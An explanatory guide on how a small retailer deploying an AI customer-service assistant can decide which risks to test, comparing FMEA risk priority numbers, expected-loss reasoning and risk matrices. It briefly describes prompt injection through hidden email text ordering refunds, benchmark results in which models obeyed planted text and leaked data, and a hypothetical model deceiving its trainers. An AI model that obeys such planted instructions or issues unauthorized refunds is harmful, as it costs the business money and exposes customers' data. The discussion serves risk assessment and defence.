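# Choosing Which AI Risks to Test on a Small Budget

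## What does a small deployer have to decide before it tests anything?

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, usually one that runs on another company's model. Such a system can go wrong in more ways than the deployer can afford to test, so the deployer has to choose which ones to test. Engineers make this kind of choice with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the specific ways a system can fail, rate each one, and multiply its ratings into a risk priority number that sets the order of work. Decision theorists instead ask how much a test's result would improve the decisions that follow from it, and call this the value of information.

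Before using either method, the deployer needs a list of what could go wrong and a realistic idea of what a test involves. It also needs to work out what it would do differently once it had the result, a step small organisations easily skip.

In this invented example, an online retailer with 25 employees uses an AI assistant to answer customers' messages, look up their orders and issue refunds. The assistant handles 40,000 conversations a year. The retailer rents the underlying model from a large developer, and currently nobody checks refunds before they go out. The owner has sorted what could go wrong into six risk categories, which are groups of similar harmful behaviours.

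| Risk category | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Refunds outside policy | A customer keeps insisting, and the assistant refunds a jacket three months after the return window closed |
| Wrong answers about policy | The assistant promises free returns on sale items, which the shop does not offer |
| Leaks of another customer's data | A customer asks about a parcel and receives the address of someone with the same surname |
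| Offensive content | The assistant joins in a customer's joke about a religion |
| Hidden instructions in customers' emails | An email carries a line in white text that orders the assistant to approve a full refund |
| Unequal treatment of customers | The same complaint earns a refund in fluent English and a refusal in broken English |

Five of the six closely match the risks in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) to applications that produce text. The exception is refunds outside policy, where the harm comes from what the assistant does with the shop's money. A retailer that copied its list from a guide to chatbots would have missed this risk.

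Recent studies have found current models failing in these ways. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, put 19 models to work in simulated companies, including an e-commerce firm, and ran each model three times on each of 41 tasks. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. In 266 runs, the model followed misleading text that the researchers had planted in the company's records, such as a customer's comment on a support ticket claiming that the company had already approved a 20% credit. In 249, it sent sensitive data to the wrong audience. Every task contained a trap, so the 40% does not indicate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. But all 19 models followed planted text at least once, so buying a leading model does not remove the risk. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM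 Agents* (2026) includes a case even closer to the retailer's, in which a shop's refund agent began a reply that was suitable for the customer but went on to include internal risk flags from the customer's profile.

### What a test consists of

A test consists of a set of inputs, a judge and a count of failures. For refunds, the inputs might be 100 scripted conversations in which customers ask for money back, some with good reason and some without. The judge decides whether the assistant did the right thing in each conversation, and the count might be 4 failures in 100. IMDA compares this to an exam, with a question paper, a teacher who marks it and a grade.

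The cheapest way to judge a test is with ordinary code. τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, has 115 retail tasks, such as changing an order or returning a delivery. An agent passes a task if it leaves the shop's database in exactly the right state and its replies contain the information the customer needed (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, value the database comparison because it gives an indisputable verdict. Code like this can check refunds well but is poor at recognising insults, so for those the retailer needs a person or a second language model with written rules. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives its model judges eight rules for an online retailer's refund agent, including that the agent must verify the customer's identity, read the policy for the item, and refund exactly the authorised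 amount. Under these rules, a correct refund still counts as a failure if the agent didn't verify the customer's identity.

Test inputs are harder to get right than one might expect. In τ-bench a language model plays the customer, and *Lost in Simulation* argues that such simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. The inputs also have to include innocent requests, or an assistant that refuses every refund would get full marks. In the study by Sadon and colleagues, Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations, but it did its task correctly in only 30 of 123 runs. The owner also has to decide what the refund policy means before anyone can mark an answer. *DRIP-R* (2026) consists entirely of retail cases in which the policy is ambiguous, and a small shop's returns page, probably written quickly, will have some ambiguities too.

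### What a test costs

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) has the best public figures on staff time, drawn from an exercise that paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Deciding what to test and how took so much of the time that most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. Thirteen of the 17 participants said finding suitable test data was a major difficulty. At $40 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost the retailer $2,000 to $4,000.

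Model fees are smaller, at least when each conversation is run only once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, puts one pass through τ-bench's 50 airline tasks at $0.31 to $180, depending on the model and the software around it. That is between less than a cent and $3.60 per conversation, so 200 conversations would cost the retailer $720 at most. But a model can answer the same message differently on different days, so a careful tester repeats each conversation. Running each one eight times would raise the maximum to $5,760.

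The retailer also has to plan for retesting whenever an agent's model, prompt or tools change, as *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) notes. It doesn't control all of those changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that some providers swap in weaker models when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone. Repeat tests can be cheaper than the original. In one case that Asgari and colleagues studied, running 100 of 500 coding tasks cut the bill from $225 to $47, and the estimate of the agent's success rate was off by only 0.8 percentage points. They picked the tasks from their descriptions, without access to the model's internals, so a deployer could do the same. This saves on fees and marking, but not on the hours spent deciding what to test in the first place.

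Delaying a launch to run tests costs money, even though no one sends an invoice for it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how evaluators with a short testing window can use basic methods to find obvious flaws, while a longer window gives more confidence but costs more to provide. If the assistant saves the retailer $1,500 of staff time a week, delaying the launch by two to four weeks costs $3,000 to $6,000, which is more than the testing hours cost.

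Specialists run into the same limits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some evaluators of the most advanced models were getting days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers. METR, a leading independent evaluator, investigated that month's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It could not query the model involved and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Money is also a limit. One pass through the standard coding test SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and a pass through its multimodal version can exceed $2,200, which *EarlyEval* (2026) says makes frequent testing unaffordable for many practitioners. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI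 agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that repeating everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

These evaluators mostly look for more serious problems than a wrongful refund, so the comparison with a shop is loose. The Singapore pilot is a closer match. Each deployer there worked with a specialist firm, but AI Verify Foundation still found that the pairs could test only a subset of the risks the deployers had prioritized. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If all six of the retailer's categories count as wide, it needs 600 to 1,200 conversations, several times what most of the professionals completed.

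### Which risks matter, which to control, which to test

Suppose the retailer can afford one or two decent tests. It has to make three separate decisions about which risks matter most, which of them to control, and which to test. The answers can differ, so the risk that looks worst may not be the one to test, as a small example with numbers shows.

One failure mode in the refunds category is that the assistant gives in when a customer keeps pressing for a refund after the return window has closed. Before running any test, the owner estimates a 20% chance that the assistant has this flaw. This estimate is called the prior. If the flaw is there, the owner expects one conversation in a hundred to end in a refund that the shop did not owe, at an average of $75. That makes 400 refunds a year, or $30,000. The expected loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by its cost, here 0.2 × $30,000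 = $6,000 a year. By doing similar sums for the other categories, however rough, the owner can see which risks matter most.

Whether to act on a risk also depends on the cost of the control, the measure that would prevent or limit the harm. The retailer could have an employee approve every refund above $50. The owner thinks this would stop 80% of wrongful refunds by value, cutting the expected loss from $6,000 to $1,200. But if there are 4,000 refunds above $50 a year and each takes three minutes to check, the checks would take 200 hours and cost $8,000. Based on what the owner knows now, the control would cost more than the $4,800 it would save.

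A deployer has fewer controls to choose from than the company that made the model. The retailer can test its whole application from the outside, by sending it messages and watching what it does, and it can test the parts it owns, such as a filter or the search through its policy pages. It usually cannot retrain the model, so it has to work on what surrounds it: the written instructions, the filters on what goes in and out, the documents the assistant consults, and the permissions and spending limits in ordinary software. Instructions do affect how the assistant handles requests. In *DRIP-R*, agents with a very helpful persona denied fewer requests than agents with a direct one, whichever model they ran on. But the outcome that replaced the denials (a full refund, a partial one, or a referral to a human) varied from model to model, so rewriting the instructions is a rather imprecise remedy.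 A cap on refunds in the payment software works the same way with any model. The retailer can also change supplier, or take away the assistant's power to refund.

Unless the law requires it, a test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the owner does. Here, the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that the flaw is present and so does not introduce the approval step. If a test showed that the flaw was present, the owner would introduce the step, because it would prevent $24,000 of losses a year for $8,000.

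Hidden instructions in customers' emails may well carry a higher expected loss, since a trick that works once can spread among fraudsters. But given the results of Sadon and colleagues, the owner should assume that some email will fool the assistant. A daily cap on refunds to any one customer takes an hour to set up, and the owner should set it up whatever a test would show, so paying to confirm the weakness first would waste money. Checking afterwards that the cap holds is worthwhile and costs little, and IMDA also places its tests after the safeguards are in. So the risk at the top of the list may need a control but no test of the underlying weakness, while a middling risk may deserve most of the testing budget because the owner is undecided about how to handle it.

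How much a test can change the owner's mind depends on its quality. Test sensitivity is the probability that a test reveals a flaw that is present. A test with 90% sensitivity would catch nine out of ten assistants that had the flaw. If the test never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the owner's estimate of the chance that the flaw is present from 20% to about 2%. Under the same assumption, a hasty test with 30% sensitivity lowers it only to about 15%, so the owner learns little from paying for it.

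## How does failure mode and effects analysis rank AI risks?

FMEA began as a US military procedure in 1949. NASA used it for the Apollo missions, and Ford adopted it in the 1970s (Fakhravar, 2020, *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process*). In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began requiring them to assess the risks of one high-risk procedure each year and expected them to use FMEA.

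Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016) give a full procedure with a rating scale in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM*, which they wrote for radiotherapy clinics on behalf of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). A clinic has something in common with a shop's AI assistant, because radiotherapy accidents come far more often from flaws in the overall process than from a machine breaking down.

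### From a map of the process to a number

People who do different parts of the work start by mapping the process. At the retailer, these might be the owner, an employee who used to answer the messages, and whoever looks after the payment software. Their map could have seven steps: a customer writes, and the assistant reads the message, finds the order, checks the returns policy, decides, instructs the payment software and replies. By contrast, a team at Johns Hopkins University mapped 269 steps in its radiotherapy service and found 159 potential failure modes.

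At each step, the team lists what could go wrong (the failure modes), then lists the causes and effects of each separately. At the "decides" step, one failure mode is the assistant giving in to pressure for a late refund. The cause might be an instruction to keep customers happy, and the effect is a loss of money. Going through the steps in order also turns up failures that nobody had worried about. At the payment step, for instance, the assistant might send the same refund twice, which isn't on the owner's original list. Language models can draft such lists, although *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes their ratings as inconsistent.

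The team then rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and detection. Huq and colleagues used this scale, with slightly more complex wording.

| Rating | Occurrence: how often the failure happens | Severity: effect on the patient | Detection: share of failures that go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | No effect | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | Inconvenience | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.05% | | 0.5% |
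| 4 | 0.1% | Minor error in the dose | 1% |
| 5 | Under 0.2% | Limited harm, or too low a dose to the tumour | 2% |
| 6 | Under 0.5% | | 5% |
| 7 | Under 1% | Potentially serious harm | 10% |
| 8 | Under 2% | | 15% |
| 9 | Under 5% | Possibly very serious harm | 20% |
| 10 | Over 5% | Catastrophe | Over 20% |

The detection column is easy to misread because a high rating means that a failure is hard to detect. A team gives a 1 to a problem it would notice at once. A team that reversed the scale would push its best-monitored risks to the top of the list.

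The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three ratings:

RPN = occurrence × severity × detection

The risk priority number (RPN) runs from 1 to 1,000. For the refund failure, the owner's earlier estimates put wrongful refunds at 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% of conversations, which gives an occurrence score of 6. The severity column describes harm to patients, so the owner has to write a new one, perhaps with 4 for a small loss of money and 10 for something that could close the shop. A $75 refund gets a 4. The owner expects most wrongful refunds to go unnoticed, so detection gets a 10. The RPN is 6 × 4 × 10 = 240.

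Huq and colleagues had the most trouble rating severity. Many failures usually do moderate harm but could occasionally kill someone, and raters tend to focus on the extreme case. The group therefore separated "wrong" doses from "very wrong" ones and rated each on its own, since the moderate version often happens more and is harder to spot. The retailer could do the same by listing a single $75 refund separately from a fraud ring that takes thousands.

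Huq and colleagues also rated every failure as though no checks were in place, so that badly placed checks would not shape the new design. The retailer can rate failures as though its own safeguards were absent, but it can't do so for the safeguards the developer built into the model, because it has never seen the model without them.

### Acting on the ratings

After finishing the ratings, the team sorts the list twice, once by RPN and once by severity. Huq and colleagues suggest marking the steps with the top 20% to 25% of RPNs, and they also marked every step with a severity of 8 or more, whatever its RPN. The team works down both lists, redesigning the process where it can and adding controls where it can't. The method doesn't set a stopping point. Huq and colleagues acknowledge that at some point a fix takes more resources than it is worth, and that this point is hard to find before the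 team has dealt with the higher-ranked risks.

They do rank the types of fix. The strongest fixes make a failure technically impossible. Automation comes next, then standard procedures, independent double checks, rules and, last, training. For the retailer, a date check in the payment software that blocks late refunds belongs at the top. The approval step for larger refunds is a double check. Rewording the assistant's instructions is closest to a rule or training, so it comes near the bottom.

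After making changes, the team rates everything again, partly because a new process can fail in new ways. An approval queue, for example, could delay refunds that customers are owed. If the approval step works as well as the owner expects, it will miss 20% of wrongful refunds. The detection rating then falls from 10 to 9, and the RPN from 240 to 216. The RPN falls by only a tenth while the expected loss falls by four-fifths, which suggests a problem with multiplying the ratings.

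### A method for choosing repairs

Engineers developed FMEA to decide what to fix. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980) helps contractors prioritize corrective actions, meaning changes to a design, process, procedure or material. It covers hardware and explicitly excludes software. Contractors sort failures into four severity classes, from catastrophic to minor, then rank them by severity and probability together. They also record how an operator would notice each failure, but don't use this in the ranking.

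The method's main strength is that it makes a team search the whole process for failures, including the dull steps. It also leaves a record of what risks the team considered, how it rated them and what it did about each one. When the retailer's supplier changes the model, the team can rate the affected rows again. A spreadsheet is enough for this, so a small business doesn't need special software.

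There is less evidence that FMEA reduces actual harm. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, 2025) cites a dental clinic with 37 staff that used FMEA on needlestick injuries. The injury rate fell from 21.6% to 5.4%, or from eight people to two. The paper also cites a hospital unit that cut its highest RPNs for medication errors by 60% but had no data on patient outcomes. A lower RPN is weak evidence of less harm when the people who made the changes also redo the ratings.

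In the foreword to its 1980 standard, the Department of Defense says the most common criticism of FMEA was its limited use in improving designs. It attributes this to analysts working too late and with too little contact with the designers. The retailer should therefore do its FMEA before it connects the assistant to the payment software, and include someone who can change that software.

Choosing a test requires information that the ratings leave out. The owner's 6 for occurrence combines a 20% chance that the assistant has a serious flaw with an 80% chance that it doesn't. Suppose the owner instead had a year of records showing that 0.2% of conversations ended in a wrongful refund. The rating would still be 6 and the expected loss still $6,000 a year, but the owner would already know how often the failure happens and would have little reason to pay for a test to find out. FMEA also has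 no rating for what a test costs or how sensitive it is. The detection rating measures the chance that a failure slips past people and checks during normal operation, not the quality of a test.

Medical physicists have nevertheless used FMEA ratings to select tests. For the *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.a*, 25 physicists with a median of 20 years' experience rated the faults that routine tests are meant to detect in linear accelerators, the machines that produce the treatment beam. A committee then used the ratings and its own judgement to choose which tests to recommend. This works better for accelerators than it would for the retailer, because each accelerator test checks one parameter of the machine, so ranking the faults comes close to ranking the tests. Clinics also repeat the tests for as long as they use the machine, to catch a fault before it harms a patient, so the tests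 are a form of control. The retailer's test is instead run before launch, so that the owner can find out whether a control is needed at all.

### FMEA applied to AI systems

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, applied the procedure of Huq and colleagues to an invented clinic where a machine-learning model analyses scans and physicians interpret the results. A hardware failure scored 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. They had no information about how likely the model itself was to be unreliable and assumed the worst about detection, which gave 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. This score can't be compared with the retailer's 240, because the two severity scales differ. In a second round they would lower the detection rating, because physicians review the output before treating anyone.

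This is convenient for a deployer that can't look inside its model, since it can assume the model is unreliable and build the process around that. But the lower rating is justified only if physicians catch the model's mistakes, and the example contains no data on how often they would. Mercolli and colleagues call the RPN a rather uncertain measure and ask whether multiplying the three ratings is meaningful at all.

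Waseem and colleagues scored a wide range of health-data risks, some involving AI, by multiplying the ratings for each risk. They drew on more than 100 studies, 15 technical standards, nine sets of incident reports and workshops with experts. Privacy breaches in patient-reported data scored highest, at 10 × 8 × 8 = 640. Unauthorized access to clinical data scored 9 × 8 × 6 = 432, and inaccurate image processing, which they trace to faulty algorithms and biased training data, scored 10 × 5 × 8 = 400.

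Small rating choices greatly changed how risks ranked in that study. Waseem and colleagues describe the detectability of three audio risks as "moderate", yet they rate poor sound quality 7, transmission errors 4 and lost recordings 3. Poor sound quality ranks first of the three with an RPN of 245, but with a detection rating of 3 it would have scored 105 and ranked last. The experts also set some priorities out of RPN order, giving inadequate backups (RPN 250) a high priority and inconsistent data formats in patients' reports (RPN 320) only a moderate one.

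*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMEA to sort alerts from an AI system that processes audit documents. It replaces detection with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. The experiment, however, used only severity classes, because the researchers had no basis for estimating probability or exposure. Across 220 runs on synthetic documents, the monitoring software produced 10,453 findings, of which 10,210 went to automatic tracking and 243 to people.

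That is 43 times less for people to read, but the figure overstates how well the method works. One monitor produced 10,057 of the findings by repeatedly reporting that the system treated every document as an invoice. Of the 243 findings sent to people, 220 arose because the simulator counted hidden computer files as missing documents, which left 23 to investigate. The researchers had also planted an error in the documents for 100 of the runs, and the monitors could not distinguish those runs from clean ones. Boston and colleagues were sorting failures that their monitors had already found, whereas a deployer choosing tests has to decide where to look before there are any findings to sort.

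In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) keep the search for failures but drop the ratings. Their proposed "AI-FMEA" table lists 12 failure modes with their causes, warning signs and controls, but no RPNs. They place failures at four levels: the technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. Their entry for unsafe actions fits the retailer well. It lists causes such as ambiguous procedures and excessive permissions, and controls such as giving the agent as few permissions as possible, checking each action independently, and providing a way to undo it. Elsewhere they measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, which is the expected loss if severity is in dollars.

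Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, come closest to using FMEA to decide what to investigate. They suggest that RPNs can help analysts choose which scenarios to quantify first. Their example is an advanced model that learns to deceive the people training it, with catastrophic severity, a low but non-zero chance of occurring and almost no chance of detection. They expect this scenario to get an extreme score, high enough to justify heavy investment in further analysis. But if "low" means an occurrence rating of 2, the RPN is 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 out of 1,000, probably too low to top a long list. The scenario would rank near the top of the second list that Huq and colleagues recommend, which is sorted by severity alone.

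## What goes wrong when risk ratings are multiplied?

The retailer's approval step cut the expected loss from late refunds by four-fifths but lowered the RPN by only a tenth. This mismatch arises because FMEA ratings are ordinal, which means they show order but not the size of the differences. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains that addition needs a scale with equal steps, as on a thermometer, and that multiplication also needs a true zero, as with money or weight. It makes no sense to say that 80°F is a third hotter than 60°F, because the zero on the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary. Ordinal ratings have neither equal steps nor a true zero, and Wheeler calls any product of them nonsense.

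Suppose failure A has a severity of 2 and an occurrence of 6, failure B has 4 for both, and detection is 1 for each. Multiplying the ratings gives A 12 and B 16, so the team works on B first. Now suppose the team had labelled its severity levels differently, writing 3 instead of 2 and 3.5 instead of 3. The levels are still in the same order (1, 3, 3.5, 4 and so on), and an ordinal scale carries no information beyond order, so both sets of labels are equally correct. But A now scores 18 and B still scores 16, which reverses the ranking even though the team's assessment of each failure hasn't changed.

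Losses measured in money pass this test. If the retailer counts them in cents instead of dollars, every expected loss becomes 100 times larger and the order stays the same.

Industry tables fix what each rating means, so people may never relabel the scale in practice, but the steps between ratings are uneven. *dP-FMEA* (Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli, 2020) reproduces a car-industry table in which an occurrence rating of 10 means a failure in about 10% of cases and a 5 means about 0.05%, so halving the rating cuts the frequency 200-fold. Going up one step doubles the frequency between 9 and 10 but multiplies it by ten between 3 and 4.

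### Gaps, ties and hidden dangers

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (Bowles, 2003) lists the practical consequences of multiplying ratings for engineers, and *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) presents Bowles's numbers for hospitals. Multiplying three ratings from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 different products, so 88% of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can never occur as scores. The gaps are widest at the top, where the highest possible scores are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. A 100-point lead there may reflect a one-point difference in a single rating.

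The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores, which means that many very different failures tie. The scores 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways. Wheeler looks at the 15 combinations that give 360, a score higher than 86% of all combinations. One is a dangerous car fault that occurs without warning in a third of vehicles but that engineers have a fair chance of catching at the design stage (10 × 9 × 4). Another is an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they can't catch at that stage (4 × 9 × 10). *Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tie in practice. Treating a patient with the wrong version of a plan scored 72, as did a collision between the machine's imaging arms and the treatment couch.

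A very severe failure can also get a low RPN if its occurrence or detection rating is low. Suppose the owner expects that about once in ten years the assistant will leak enough customer data to close the shop, at a cost of $500,000. Severity is 10. Occurrence is 1, the lowest rating on the scale the retailer borrowed from radiotherapy, where it stands for 0.01%, or four conversations a year. Even with the worst detection rating, the RPN is 1 × 10 × 10 = 100, well below the 240 for late refunds. Yet the expected loss is $50,000 a year, compared with $6,000 for the refunds. The leak would rank near the top of the second list that Huq and colleagues recommend, but only because that list is sorted by severity and ignores the RPN.

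Small disagreements about a rating can also change the score a lot. A failure rated 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection scores 192, as does one rated 8, 3 and 8. If one team member persuades the others to raise both severity ratings by one point, the first score rises by 64 points to 256, while the second rises by only 24 to 216.

### Would a second team get the same ranking?

In 2009 Shebl and colleagues asked two teams from the same English hospital trust to do separate FMEAs of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the results. Each team found about 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. One team's RPNs totalled 1,165 and the other's 4,518, or roughly 23 and 90 per failure. The teams did not agree on the five most serious failures. They made 26 and 39 recommendations, and nine were the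 same.

Two teams are a very small sample, and some of the gap in the totals must come from the different lists. Still, the two teams would have spent the money differently, and a manager who commissions an FMEA wants to know whether another competent team would spend it on the same things.

Shebl and colleagues later compared the two analyses with the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, including seven missed doses. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Staff don't report everything that goes wrong, so the teams may have been closer to the truth about frequency. But they also left out missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, and that is harder to excuse.

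Some disagreement reflects real differences between workplaces. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021), two radiotherapy centres rated the same technique. A corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment time ranked first at one centre and 15th at the other, largely because the second centre, which checked its manual calculation a second time, gave a detection rating almost three times lower. In the study by Rangel and colleagues, nine physicists from different cancer centres also disagreed most about detection, even after discussing it.

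This makes it risky for a deployer to borrow scores from published tables. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) collected 475 high-risk failures with RPNs but warns readers not to use the ratings for any analysis, because scales, definitions and scoring methods varied between studies.

### Colour-coded grids have similar flaws

Many organisations skip the multiplication and use a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. They colour the cells green, yellow or red and deal with the risks in red cells first. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox worked out how well such a grid can match a ranking by expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his proofs, which treat each risk's probability and severity as single numbers between 0 and 1 and define risk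 as their product.

Poor resolution means that the grid can't rank two risks of the same colour. If risks fall evenly and independently across the grid, choosing between two of the same colour is no better than picking at random. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs, in some cases less than 10%.

Even a grid coloured as well as possible can rank two risks in the wrong order when at least one of them is yellow. Cox set three modest requirements for colouring a grid. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A small rise in probability and severity must not turn green straight into red. Equal risks should get the same colour, as far as a grid allows at the two extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all three requirements. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell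 is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

Suppose a risk matrix divides probability and severity into equal thirds. A risk with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.35 falls in the yellow middle cell. A risk with a probability of 0.3 and a severity of 0.95 falls in a green cell in the bottom row. Their products are about 0.12 and 0.29, so the green risk is more than twice as large as the yellow one. No choice of colours removes the problem, because the cells have straight edges and lines of equal risk are curved.

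A risk grid can do worse than random only if frequent failures tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a two-by-two grid rates a risk low if its probability and severity are both below 0.5, high if both are above 0.5, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that probability and severity add up to 0.75 for every risk on the list. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated medium, though their product is only 0.035. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, though their product is 0.14. Every medium risk on this list has a product below 0.125 and every low risk has one above it, so the grid gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, while flipping a coin would get about half of them right.

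This example is extreme because it puts all the risks on one line, and a weaker negative correlation may do less damage. But the more common risks on the retailer's list do tend to be less severe. Wrong answers about returns are common and do little harm, while a ruinous data leak is rare.

Replacing numbers with words can also reverse a ranking. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) repeats an example in which analysts rate two germs on three traits from 1 to 6, then label 1 and 2 low, 3 and 4 medium, and 5 and 6 high. One germ is rated 3, 3 and 6, and the other 4, 4 and 4. With labels, the first looks worse because it has two mediums and a high, while the second has three mediums. But if the true risk is the product of the three numbers, the second is worse, by 64 to 54. This can happen whenever one label covers more than one value.

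### How much a bad formula can cost

These arguments show that a ranking can be wrong, but not how much benefit is lost by following it. Pannell and Gibson (2014), in *Testing metrics to prioritise environmental projects*, estimated this loss for conservation funding. They generated sets of 100 hypothetical projects, using realistic ranges from 129 real ones, mostly in Australia. For each set, they chose projects by the ratio of benefits to costs until the money ran out. They calculated the benefit by multiplying the value of the environmental asset, the improvement, the share of people who would adopt the new practices, and the probability of success, with a discount for delay. Then they chose again with a flawed formula and measured how much benefit was lost, on average, over 1,000 sets.

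| How the projects were chosen | Loss with 2.5% of the money needed to fund everything | Loss with 10% | Loss with 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 89% | 81% | 55% |
| Ignoring cost | 35% | 26% | 9% |
| Adding weighted scores instead of multiplying | 23% | 7% | 2% |
| Adding weighted scores and ignoring cost | 42% | 30% | 12% |
| Right formula, with typical errors of 30% in the benefit estimates | 13% | 10% | 1% |

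Poor formulas do the most harm when budgets are tightest, so they are a particular problem for a small deployer. Using rough inputs in the right formula did less harm than leaving out cost, so the retailer is better off roughly estimating the cost of each fix than omitting it.

However, the simulation doesn't measure the RPN's own error. Pannell and Gibson tested formulas that added when they should have multiplied or that left something out, but none that multiplied ordinal ratings. They also assumed that the benefit-cost ratio was correct. The closest match to the RPN is the formula that ignores cost, since the RPN also leaves out what a fix would cost. The loss from ignoring cost depends on how much costs vary. They varied enormously among the conservation projects, and a deployer whose options all cost about the same would lose much less. But a deployer's guess about a new AI system could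 easily be wrong by a factor of ten, far more than the 30% in the simulation.

### Replacing the product with a table or a code

In 2019 two carmakers' associations, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, introduced Action Priority as a replacement for the RPN. A team still rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but then looks up the combination in a table to find whether its priority is high, medium or low. The team must act on high priorities, should act on medium ones, and need only keep watching low ones. The table gives severity the most weight and detection the least.

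The table involves no arithmetic on the levels, so relabelling them doesn't change a failure's priority. The priority also stays the same when other failures are added or removed. Rangel and colleagues found this useful when their list shrank from 46 failures to 37 and then grew to 63. Under Huq and colleagues' older method, each change moved the cut-off for the top quarter of RPNs. The older method also took Rangel and colleagues more than twice as long to apply.

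They also concluded that Action Priority seemed less affected by differences between raters, but their counts don't support this. They combined the nine physicists' ratings in three ways. Action Priority selected 8 of the 63 failures with average ratings, 38 with the highest rating anyone gave, and 7 with the highest severity, lowest occurrence and average detection. The older method selected 24, 30 and 30, respectively. Its counts are steadier partly because there is always a top quarter, but Action Priority's count still varied from 7 to 38 depending on how the raters' disagreements were settled.

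Action Priority doesn't always bring severe failures to the top either. In the version with 7 selected, the table put 16 of the 19 failures with a severity of 8 or more in the low category, including a collision between the machine and a patient, which had a severity of 9. A low priority may be reasonable for something that almost never happens, but this version used the lowest occurrence rating that any of the nine physicists had given. The table also has only three categories for 1,000 combinations, so it produces more ties than the RPN, and it leaves out costs.

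Wheeler's own replacement is a three-digit code. The team rates each factor from 1 to 5, writes the digits in the order severity, occurrence, detection, and sorts the codes from highest to lowest. All 125 combinations get different codes, relabelling can't change the order, and a failure can't rank below a less severe one. The drawback is that the other two ratings matter only when severity is tied. A failure coded 511, which almost never happens and which the team would spot at once, ranks above one coded 455, which happens constantly and goes unnoticed.

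### Revised scores

Other engineers kept the three ratings and changed the formula. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) compares several versions. The table below also shows each formula's scores for failures A and B from the start of this section, using their original ratings.

| Formula | Different scores | Most combinations sharing a score | A | B |
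|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the ratings (RPN) | 120 | 24 | 12 | 16 |
| Sum of the ratings | 28 | 75 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of 3 raised to the power of each rating | 220 | 6 | 741 | 165 |
| Occurrence × detection × *e* raised to the power of severity | 420 | 4 | 44 | 218 |
| Logarithm of the product | 120 | 24 | 1.08 | 1.20 |

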